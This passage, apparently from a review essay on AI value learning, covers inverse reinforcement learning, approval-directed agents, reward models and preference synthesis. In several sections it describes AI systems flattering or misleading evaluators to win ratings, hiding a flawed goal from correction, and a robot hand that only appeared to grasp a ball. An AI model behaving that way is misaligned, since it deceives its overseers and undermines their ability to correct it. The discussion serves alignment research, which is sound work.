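This ambiguity doesn't matter if the AI only has to find the best actions in the same environment, where the same actions are best under all the remaining reward functions. It can matter a great deal in other environments. If the coin is biased and lands heads 90% of the time, the bet is worth 8 on average under one of the two reward functions and still 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's consequences differ from those in training, its expected reward under the learned function could be any number. The proof requires rewards to depend on an action's outcome, as they do in the bet.

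Observing the same person in several environments can reduce this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that the learned reward function will transfer if the environments are sufficiently varied, even if the function is not fully determined. Here, "sufficiently varied" means that the environments' transition matrices, which list the probabilities of moving between states, are linearly independent. Variety does not help when the planner is unknown, because an anti-rational Ben with reversed preferences would behave exactly like ordinary Ben in every environment.

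Behaviour can leave a person's beliefs ambiguous as well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out which actions an agent might take after its environment changes, when the observer does not know the agent's model of the world.

### Adding assumptions

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner with a few good normative assumptions might be able to infer the rest from data.

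Shah gives some candidate assumptions in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, such as that regret is bad, or that lying about one's values resembles lying about facts. A commenter there suggested that people understand each other by simulating other minds on their own, similar brains, and noted that we find it harder to infer the goals of people whose brains work unusually. Armstrong's chosen assumption relies on the comparisons people make within their mental models.

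Some assumptions of this kind already work in software. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues modelled people as planners who search a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Their system can infer a goal even from a plan that fails, because the model allows for such failures.

A bad assumption about how rational people are can lead to seriously wrong conclusions about their values. In the discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) considers someone who says they are blissfully happy while another person points a gun at them. A sensible model of people implies that the speaker is lying, but a model that assumes perfect rationality implies that the speaker enjoys being threatened.

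### Looking inside the brain

The theorem concerns what people do, so information about how they decide might avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

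An observer could tell which she wants from her decision process. If she wants money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. If she wants Bob, it estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls when it is below one half. However, the observer would need to know which variable in the process represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain are not labelled.

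In a question to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that takes a snapshot of it and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Writing that function still requires normative assumptions, but they may be easier to find because brain data could rule out pairs that fit the behaviour but not the process behind it. For example, if Ben's brain compares the two drinks before he presses the button, he is not following the "always tea" planner.

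### Combining several kinds of evidence

Asking people what they want does not avoid the theorem, because speech is behaviour too. An anti-rational Ben who wanted coffee would tell us he wanted tea. Shah suggests assuming that conclusions drawn from speech and from actions should mostly agree, and adding rules for cases where they don't. When he wrote, he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts.

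Even when the planner is known, combining sources of data helps only sometimes. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each resolves something the other leaves open. But in a single environment, most of the common sources appear to leave similar ambiguities. People's comparisons between courses of events show how much better one option is than another if their random errors have exactly the form that noisy rationality assumes, whereas perfectly consistent answers would show only how the options rank.

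### Learning biases and rewards together

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well a learner could do with weak assumptions about the planner. They represented the planner by a neural network that took a map and a reward function and returned a policy. They could adjust the network to match observed behaviour, or hold it fixed and adjust the reward function.

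They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks, yet it does not exclude the reversed pair. So they tried two additions. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards for some tasks, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards for the other tasks. In the other, it knew no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

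The demonstrators were simulated. They moved around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or subject to one of two forms of hyperbolic discounting. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. Every learner saw 8,000 demonstrations, and the version with known rewards had the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

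| Learner's planner | Optimal demonstrator | Noisily rational demonstrator | Average over all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87.3 | 8.5 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed noisily rational | 73.9 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.9 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 88.5 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
| Network, learned with the rewards, no special start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
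| Exact calculation, assumed optimal | 98.1 | 8.7 | 71.9 |

The learner with no special start did about as badly as one would expect from the theorem. Shah told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that such a learner finds a planner and a reward function that together fit the behaviour, but that the reward function is essentially arbitrary. Since the grids contained penalties as well as rewards, an agent acting on an arbitrary reward function should earn about zero on average.

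With either addition, learning the planner worked better on average than both fixed assumptions. Known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the learner scored over 98%, compared with about 75–77% for a learner that assumed noisy rationality. On these demonstrators, the version that started near optimal did no better than the learner that assumed noisy rationality.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the neural network's approximations hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. They based this on the optimal demonstrator, for which an exact calculation scored 98.1%. Learning looks better in the averages, because the exact calculation did very badly with some of the noisy demonstrators. The exact calculation worked best when its assumption about the person was right, and a value learner cannot take that for granted.

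Shah later became more sympathetic to noisy rationality. He told Filan that it has the main properties a model of people needs, though he still expected it to lead to wrong inferences when people make systematic mistakes. Filan suggested creating tasks with approximately known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they should be worth twice as much as one. This holds if people value a chance of the prize in proportion to its probability, which is an assumption about their planner.

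More recent work continues in both directions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but proposes learning the mapping from behaviour to rewards directly, without a separate model of the planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates people's biases using an explicit model of planning that includes attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for learning how people fall short of optimal behaviour assume a fixed policy, whereas people change their behaviour as they learn.

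Known rewards are easiest to find in narrow tasks, such as reaching a marked square or winning a prize. Nobody can supply the correct reward for a choice about population ethics, so an ambitious value learner trained on tasks with known rewards would have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in that choice as they do about prizes.

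## Learning which actions people approve of

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about inferring people's values from their behaviour. An AI could skip that inference by using an approval function, which scores its actions, instead of a utility function, which scores outcomes. What Ben would say about an action is part of his behaviour, so an AI can try to predict it without first separating his values from his mistakes.

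The drawback is that Ben's ratings will contain mistakes too. Christiano proposes predicting the ratings a person would give with more time to think. This requires the normative assumption that slower judgements are better, which is much milder than assuming a complete error model.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano imagines an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action *a* if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

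$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Hugh's rating of } a\big]$$

Christiano supposes that Arthur has a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur uses it to predict how Hugh would rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide.

Hugh doesn't actually spend those hours, so he can oversee many agents at once. Christiano keeps the imagined reflection short because thinking for a very long time might change Hugh, who might come to care less about the real world or convince himself that he is living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk are close to ordinary life, and Arthur can predict their result more easily.

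Arthur doesn't need his own goal about the distant future. Hugh may think about long-term consequences, and Christiano wants him to rate actions higher when he expects them to turn out better. But Hugh only has to compare the actions available now, so nobody has to write or learn a function that ranks every possible future. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur predicts what Hugh would approve of then. Hugh can also approve of repairs to Arthur's design, or of being replaced by a wiser overseer.

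A game of chess shows how the two targets can recommend different actions. Suppose Arthur has three options:

| Action | Chance of winning | Hugh's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the opponent's clock | 95% | 0 |
| Sacrifice the queen, for reasons too deep for Hugh to follow | 90% | 0.2 |
| Make a solid move with a knight | 60% | 0.8 |

An AI with a utility function that counts only wins would tamper with the clock. If the function also included a large penalty for cheating, the AI would sacrifice the queen, the best move. Arthur moves the knight, so he does worse than an AI with the right utility function, but he avoids the cheating that a carelessly written one would lead to.

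Christiano accepts this drawback. The quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by his own ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower, because an action has to look good to both of them. Christiano suggests raising the limit by giving Hugh powerful computers, assistants or the benefit of hindsight in the imagined rating process. Hugh could also rate much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play Arthur should examine next. He might see that the queen sacrifice deserves a closer look, even if he would never have played it. If Arthur makes billions of such decisions and Hugh can (hypothetically) think about each of them, the whole system may play far better than Hugh.

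The scale of the ratings matters as well. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives. Hugh should penalise a fatal crossing much more heavily than needless caution, for example by giving 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to staying put when the bridge would have held. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has a slightly higher one.

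Christiano expects mistakes in this set-up to do less harm than mistakes in a utility function. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do careless work, and Hugh would probably notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from Hugh, who would correct it. However, Arthur's own thinking could reintroduce goals. If he chose calculations because they helped him predict Hugh accurately, accurate prediction would become a goal. To avoid this, Christiano proposes that Arthur also choose his internal steps by Hugh's approval. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent that way.

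### Predicting approval and trying to win it

Whether an AI has a reason to manipulate the person who rates its actions depends on how it uses the ratings. Suppose Hugh would normally rate an honest report 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, but flattery would put him in such a good mood that he would rate everything 0.3 higher. An AI that maximizes the rating it receives will flatter him, because the flattering report would get 0.8 and the honest one 0.6. Arthur instead compares the ratings Hugh would give both reports in the same mood. The honest report gets the higher rating whether Hugh is in a normal mood (0.6 against 0.5) or a good one (0.9 against 0.8), so Arthur gives the honest report.

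Steven Byrnes (2026) defends this part of Christiano's idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, although he rejects the training methods Christiano later proposed for it. Following Abram Demski, he compares it to the remedy for a simpler problem, in which an AI that maximises the output of its utility function may edit the function to give higher numbers. The remedy is for the AI to judge plans by its current utility function, which usually gives a low score to the plan to edit it. Similarly, the overseer as they are now should give a low score to a plan to brainwash them.

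This approach requires an overseer to judge the AI's plans before it carries them out. Byrnes explains that a real person could not do this because there would probably be billions or trillions of plans, expressed in terms of the AI's own model of the world, which people may not understand. So the AI needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute may be wrong. Even a faithful imitation would be limited by what the overseer knows. If the AI is inventing a new technology and considers an experiment that the overseer has never heard of, the imitation can't show whether the experiment is a good idea.

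Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work in a similar way. Someone who admires an honest friend may take pride in being honest. They would like the friend's praise but don't want to get it by deception, because they imagine the friend's reaction while still considering the deception. A commenter objected that nothing corrects the imagined friend if that friend's opinions drift away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was offering an example to learn from and had no plan for building such a system. The example shows that a mind can use imagined approval to choose between plans, but people also deceive their friends, and Byrnes says that other considerations can outweigh the pride.

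### Training a reward model

Developers of language models already use a rough learned substitute for human approval. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general method. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, and a second system, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to get high scores from the reward model. The user does not have to judge every attempt, which would be impractical when an agent needs weeks of play to learn a video game.

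Leike and colleagues assume that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, which they find plausible because most people can learn the intentions of others. They also assume that judging a result is easier than producing it for many of the tasks we care about. They mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging a one-word answer may be as hard as finding it, but checking an explanation of the answer is usually easier than writing one.

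For language models, the feedback often consists of comparisons. A person reads a prompt *x* and two answers, and picks the one they prefer. The reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a score *r*. To connect the scores with the choices, its designers assume noisy rationality, as in the cake example. With β = 1 and two options, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{person prefers } y_w \text{ to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

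Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the answer the person chose, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the one they rejected, and σ is a name for the function in the middle, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the average of the following loss over all the recorded comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the network scores the chosen answer 0.8 higher than the rejected one, it gives the person's choice a probability of 69% and the loss is about 0.37. If it scores the chosen answer 0.8 lower, the probability falls to 31% and the loss rises to about 1.17. Adjusting the network to reduce the loss therefore tends to raise the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

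The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change it. The comparisons therefore show which of two answers people prefer but not whether either is acceptable, and anyone who wants to use the scores to rule out answers has to find a threshold in some other way.

Designers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it scores the person's chosen answer higher. Perfect accuracy may be impossible because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the best possible model will agree with a randomly chosen person about that pair only 70% of the time. High accuracy also shows only that the model predicts the choices people made, perhaps in a hurry, whereas Christiano's rule uses the ratings they would give after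 a few hours' thought.

An answer to a prompt is a single action, so a reward model for answers is close to an approval function. But unlike in Christiano's rule, the agent acts first and then receives a score, so training can reinforce behaviour that sways or misleads the people giving the feedback. In the example with the two reports, training would reinforce flattery. Strong optimisation can also find answers that the reward model overrates.

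*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. According to the review, this can reduce complex, culturally situated concepts to choices between two options. The review also describes a move from human annotators to synthetic data and language models as judges. A reward model trained on a language model's judgements learns that model's predictions of what people would prefer, including its errors. Testing the reward model on further judgements from the same language model will not reveal those errors.

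### When people misjudge what the AI did

Even careful raters can only approve of what they believe the AI has done. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it were holding it, so people gave it positive feedback. Similarly, in a 2024 study, trained language models misled evaluators with limited time or expertise into thinking that the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

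*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that the learner model what the evaluator believes. If someone praises the robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, the learner should conclude that they value grasping and train the hand to grasp the ball.

They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as "the hand holds the ball". Each feature ω has a weight *R*(ω), which is positive if the evaluator likes the feature and negative if they dislike it. Let λ<sub>ω</sub>(ξ) be the extent to which feature ω is really present in a course of events ξ, and let ε<sub>ω</sub>(*o*) be the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present after making the observation *o*. The true value of the events and the evaluator's feedback are then

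$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \varepsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

The weights are the same in both sums. A human belief model consists of the features, the functions λ and ε, and any restrictions on the weights that the designers know in advance. The learner finds the weights from the feedback, then uses them to calculate the true values.

In one of their examples, a person evaluates computer code. In a simplified version, only two features matter: whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. Program A works but has a hole that the evaluator overlooks, and program B works and has no hole. The evaluator rates both 1. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer that holes do not matter. A learner with the right model of the evaluator's beliefs will infer only that working code is worth 1, because the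 evaluator has not yet reacted to a hole. Now suppose the evaluator spots a hole in program C, which also works, and rates it −4. The weight of a hole must then be −5, so the true value of program A is also −4, despite its rating of 1.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the evaluator's feedback determines the value of every course of events. The model of the code evaluator becomes complete when program C is added. More generally, a model is complete if the real features of every possible course of events can be obtained by scaling and adding the combinations of features that the evaluator believes they have observed. The learner may therefore be able to learn people's values even if they misjudge many individual cases, provided it knows how they misjudge them.

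#### Belief model covering

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, let alone an exact account of their beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore ask how much a designer's belief model can differ from the true one. In their terms, the designer's model *covers* the true model if it can represent everything the true model can. For every permitted set of weights in the true model, the designer's model must have a permitted set that gives the same feedback for every observation and the same value to every course of events. The two models can use entirely different features.

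They prove that if the designer's model covers the true model and is complete, any weights in it that reproduce all the feedback will give the correct value to every possible course of events. If it covers the true model but is incomplete, the correct values are still among the candidates, but there may be more wrong candidates than there would be with the true model.

This creates a trade-off, which the paper illustrates with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button, but watches from below and cannot see how high up anything is. The evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation, so mirror images have the same value. A designer's model that allows only reward functions with this symmetry covers the true model and is complete. If the designer allows all rewards for pressing, symmetrical or not, the model still covers the true one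 but is no longer complete. It could contain a reward function that gives 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. The two arrangements look the same from below, so the two rewards cancel in the feedback and the learner cannot rule this function out.

Lang and Forré suggest building the designer's model from the internal representations of large AI models. That model would cover the true one if a linear function could translate those representations into the evaluator's features, for both what happened and what the evaluator believes. Some evidence that this might be possible comes from sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and the guarantee depends on idealised feedback, because the main theory assumes the evaluator can put an exact number on each observation.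 It would also be hard to confirm that a model covers the true one. Researchers can use the feedback to check that a model reproduces people's ratings, but the model must also represent the true values, which the learner is still trying to find.

A belief model is a partial error model. It corrects for what the evaluator failed to see or understand, but doesn't correct how they weigh the things they value. If temptation makes someone rate cake too highly even though they know exactly what they are eating, a perfect belief model will reproduce the mistake.

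### Language models as ready-made models of human values

A system that could assign probabilities to sentences about Hugh's opinions was hypothetical when Christiano wrote about Arthur. Today anyone can describe an action to a language model and ask how a thoughtful person would rate it after thinking about it for a few hours. The answer may be wrong, but the model has learned a good deal about what people approve of without anyone collecting ratings for the purpose.

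In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that such systems have made value identification easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. Value identification means specifying a function that separates valuable outcomes from others about as well as an ordinary person would. His evidence is everyday experience with GPT-4, then a leading language model, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. In a 2017 talk, Soares had described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that.

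Barnett distinguishes value identification from understanding. An AI could understand human values but lie about them or refuse to answer, and then nobody could use its knowledge. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, so he expects people will soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome is good or bad and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising that function.

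Barnett quotes Soares as saying that past writers expected a capable AI to work out what people value by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, and that the hard part would be making it care about those values. Barnett agrees that making an AI care is a separate problem from having it learn what people value, but he argues that the Institute's researchers had presented both as difficult. He points out that Soares wrote in a report on value learning that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

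Much of this dispute is about who predicted what, though Barnett himself thinks present arguments matter far more. People also disagree about what would count as success. If "human values" means the judgements people give when asked, a language model can supply a rough version of them, but matching an average person's answers is not enough if the term means the conclusions people would reach after ideal deliberation, as in Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement, and treats Coherent Extrapolated Volition as something to hope for rather than a minimum for avoiding catastrophe.

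His standard seems too low for ambitious value learning. An average person's answers about population ethics are probably confused, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the confusion. But the standard seems reasonable for a less demanding purpose, such as recognising that most people would object to a particular lie.

An AI can recognise that people would object to the lie and still tell it. Its predictions of approval govern its behaviour only if they determine what it does, as they do by definition in Arthur's case. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might be predicting human morality without caring about it, or lying about its motives. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour in training generalised as one might naturally expect from a human, though he adds that this doesn't show that AIs smarter than humans will be easy to align. Asking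 an AI ethical questions mainly tests its predictions. Testing whether approval governs its behaviour would require watching what it does when an action that people would disapprove of helps it complete its task.

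## Building a utility function from partial preferences

If behaviour and ratings both contain mistakes, an AI could look for values in the thinking behind them. Armstrong made this the starting point of a research agenda he published in June 2019. It describes how an AI could find one person's individual preferences at one moment and combine them into a single utility function, which he calls *U*<sub>H</sub> (H for human).

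In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong said that people tend to have strong opinions about how to combine partial preferences. He thinks finding the partial preferences is more important, because that step defines what human preferences are made of. He gave the approach about a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would be very useful to other approaches.

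### Finding partial preferences

Someone wondering whether to walk or run home has a small mental model of the choice. It might include how tired they are, whether a friend is waiting and how they would look running down the street, but it leaves out unrelated facts such as Sweden's GDP. If they judge within this model that running is better, Armstrong calls the judgement a partial preference. It compares situations along one dimension and holds everything else constant. "I wish I were rich" is another example.

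In *Partial preferences and models*, he divides a description of the world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which they are ignoring. Let *y*⁺ be the foreground with running in it, *y*⁻ the foreground with walking, and *Z* the set of normal backgrounds. A partial preference for running then means

$$y^- + z \prec y^+ + z \quad \text{for all } z \in Z$$

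where + joins a foreground and a background into a complete world, and ≺ means "is worse than". The restriction to normal backgrounds matters. If a space probe were about to land on the person's head, that would affect how fast they went home, even though they had never considered it. Armstrong later replaced this definition with a preorder, a ranking that can leave some pairs of worlds uncompared. He said this could express everything he needed but was a less intuitive picture of how people think.

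Armstrong's normative assumption is that people's preferences are in their mental models. This gets around the theorem he proved with Mindermann, which concerns only behaviour. Under this assumption, when people knowingly lie about what they want, their words differ from their mental models, so an AI could trust what they say more when they have no reason to lie.

People have only a few of these models in mind at any moment, so Armstrong fills in the rest with what they would think if someone asked them short hypothetical questions. He also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect the relationship to make them happy and respected, *U*<sub>H</sub> will include happiness and respect but will count against the relationship.

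### Grounding the symbols

An AI can't use a mental model until it knows what the parts of the model refer to. This is the symbol grounding problem, which also stopped an observer from reading Alice's chance of winning at poker out of her brain. Armstrong proposes to solve it by prediction. Suppose we guess that a pattern of neural activity means hunger. If the guess is right, the pattern should help us predict that the person will soon eat. If the pattern appears only when they are having sex, the guess was wrong and "sex" is a better label.

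The labels needn't be perfectly precise. Armstrong usually associates a cinema with darkness, seats and a projector, and he is sure that an empty patch of the Sahara at noon is much less of a cinema. He calls such a collection of associated ideas a web of connotations. However, the method must limit which patterns count, since a sufficiently contrived pattern will match almost anything by accident.

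In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner doubts that training an AI to predict people will give it the right concepts. He thinks values appear only in descriptions that are more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI that is scored only on prediction, and has plenty of computing power, will tend towards more detailed descriptions because they predict better. A commenter replied that this could be an advantage if the AI found a good way to express our values in those terms. Steiner answered that the choice of description affects how a value extends to new cases. Today, following "I want to be healthy" and following a list of what each organ should be doing lead to much the same actions. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might happily replace their organs with machines, while an AI that had learned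 the list would try to stop them.

Steiner also considered an AI that learns from text and sensory data together, so that people could use words to pick out the concepts they want. He expected this to fail with unlimited resources, for the same reason, but thought something like it might work in practice. This looks more likely now than it did in 2019. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that language models, by imitating human text, may approximate the meanings of many evaluative words. This does not answer Steiner's argument about much more powerful systems, but it makes grounding everyday concepts like health seem much easier.

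### Extending preferences to new situations

A partial preference is too narrow to guide an AI. Knowing that someone would rather see a film tonight with a friend than alone tells us little about what they would want next year. Armstrong therefore groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover every possible situation. The preference about tonight's film would become part of a general judgement about films and company, which would have to settle whether virtual reality counts as being with a friend if it really feels that way. He wrote in the agenda that standard machine learning should already be able to do this step.

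Wei Dai disagreed. He values positive conscious experiences, but he cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem and suggested that an AI might have to learn how people do philosophy. Armstrong conceded that machine learning could not yet do this, but said that the problem belonged under symbol grounding. That seems to move the difficulty without reducing it, because we can't check whether a strange machine is conscious the way we can test a label for hunger by watching whether the person eats.

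Armstrong agrees that such gaps are the hardest part. He told the Future of Life Institute that it is relatively easy to deal with human values that are contradictory, changeable and open to manipulation, but harder when people have no preferences about situations they have never considered. He imagines people who have been bred to strongly want to be slaves but who do not particularly enjoy it. Our objections to slavery assume that it is involuntary, and we are used to people more or less enjoying what they want. Neither is true here, so our intuitions conflict.

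As a precaution, he gives preferences about extreme situations less weight in *U*<sub>H</sub>, which might also penalize such situations slightly, because he thinks they are more likely to bring a large loss than a large gain. This would not rule out the world of *Star Trek*, which has advanced technology but raises choices we can describe in familiar terms.

### Weights and meta-preferences

The AI now has a collection of preferences that often conflict. Armstrong gives each one a weight according to how strongly the person holds it, multiplies its scores by that weight, and adds the results. Suppose Alice likes dessert, with a weight of 3, and cares about her health, with a weight of 4:

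| How often Alice eats dessert | Dessert score | Health score | Total | Total with dessert weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Once a week | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 3.95 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A weekly dessert has the highest total, 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.7. Armstrong expects adding preferences together to produce many such compromises, because very few human preferences are exact opposites.

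Alice may also wish that cravings had less influence on her. In Armstrong's scheme, this meta-preference changes the weights of her other preferences. If it halves the weight of dessert, the totals become those in the last column and "never" wins by 0.05. "Never" would not win if dessert kept a weight above 1.6.

The result also depends on the scale of the scores, which here runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. In 2019 Armstrong chose mean-max normalisation, which gives the best outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. If the average is taken over these three options, the dessert scores become 1, 0 and −1, and the health scores become −1.5, 0.5 and 1. A weekly dessert still wins at a weight of 3 and loses at 1.5, but the weight above which it wins rises from 1.6 to 2. If the meta-preference reduced the weight of dessert to 1.8, the two scales would give Alice different diets. Armstrong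 says he has not found a scale with all the desirable formal properties, and that several seem acceptable.

He treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, as more fragile. By default he combines them using a smoothed minimum, so the lowest scores count most. If they were simply added, an AI could sacrifice Alice's honesty as long as it gave her enough of something else.

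*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot's answers vary when the same question is phrased differently, and it has a meta-preference about the synthesis itself, which is to give less weight to preferences that vary a lot. At first, Armstrong also left rationality to preferences about the synthesis, but in *Toy model #6* he suggests making it an explicit part of resolving conflicts. To avoid circularity, he orders meta-preferences and lets each affect only those below it. This excludes preferences that refer to themselves, such as "simple meta-preferences should count for less", and he has no full solution for these.

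The robot example also shows how the procedure handles a missing comparison. The robot dislikes objects moving along its conveyor belt, but has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one on the floor. The utility function needs a number for both, so the procedure sets the average value of an egg on the belt equal to its value elsewhere. As a result, an egg near the start of the belt scores higher than one on the floor, which Armstrong says goes against common sense. Another of the robot's meta-preferences, that only the bins should matter, removes the problem, but a real person might not have a meta-preference that does this.

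Steiner is wary of relying on meta-preferences at all, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI implemented them. In the mild example of Alice's diet, she wanted her cravings to influence her less, and the procedure took away dessert altogether.

### Looking for disasters

Armstrong wants the designers to check the finished *U*<sub>H</sub>, although the person's other preferences already give some protection against bad extrapolation. For example, the AI might combine someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth and wrongly extrapolate from them that it should kill everyone. If the person also has a strong preference against killing everyone, including that preference should push *U*<sub>H</sub> away from this conclusion. Armstrong also suggests testing the procedure in toy environments and checking it against worries that are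 hard to express as ordinary preferences.

He also expects a sound procedure to tolerate small changes. An AI that gives equal weight to a population's total and average welfare may build a very different world from one that weights them 45 to 55. He thinks we should find both worlds acceptable once all our other preferences are included. Alice's case supports him on the weights. Near the switching point, a tiny change in weight gives her a different diet, but the two diets have almost the same total. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, an error in one weight can never lower the chosen diet's total by more than the size of the error. A wrongly extended concept is more dangerous because it can give a high score to something Alice would hate.

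The check must also rely on somebody's judgement. Armstrong's procedure removes preferences that depend on factual errors, but if the person is cruel, *U*<sub>H</sub> will reflect that cruelty. Armstrong also expects most people to reject any machine-generated account of their preferences, simply because it came from a machine. He sees no way to include this preference, because the synthesis that best satisfied it would be one that nobody used.

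### Why construct a utility function at all?

Human preferences are nothing like a utility function, and Armstrong doesn't claim otherwise, but he wants to build one from them, mainly for stability. Someone who prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and mousse to maple pie could keep swapping desserts forever. In practice they would notice and stop, but where they stopped would depend on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects people to remove such inconsistencies as they become better able to change their own minds, and he would rather settle the result deliberately than let it drift. He adds that a utility function can be as complicated as we like, so if someone actually wants their choices to depend on the order of events, their utility function can include that.

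Armstrong calls *U*<sub>H</sub> constructed because he does not believe there is a correct one to discover. When he ranked the *Star Wars* films, he noticed that most of the ranking did not exist until he made it, and that he would have made a different one in another mood. He was sure of only a few points, such as how bad *The Phantom Menace* was.

Steiner took this further, arguing that a person is a collection of atoms and that preferences make sense only within some simplified model of that person. Once we have chosen a model and a procedure for learning values, there are no other "actual preferences" against which the AI could check its answer. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising *U*<sub>H</sub> rather than learning it. Steiner found the idea liberating, but worried about how to explain to the public that an AI would not be learning what they really want.

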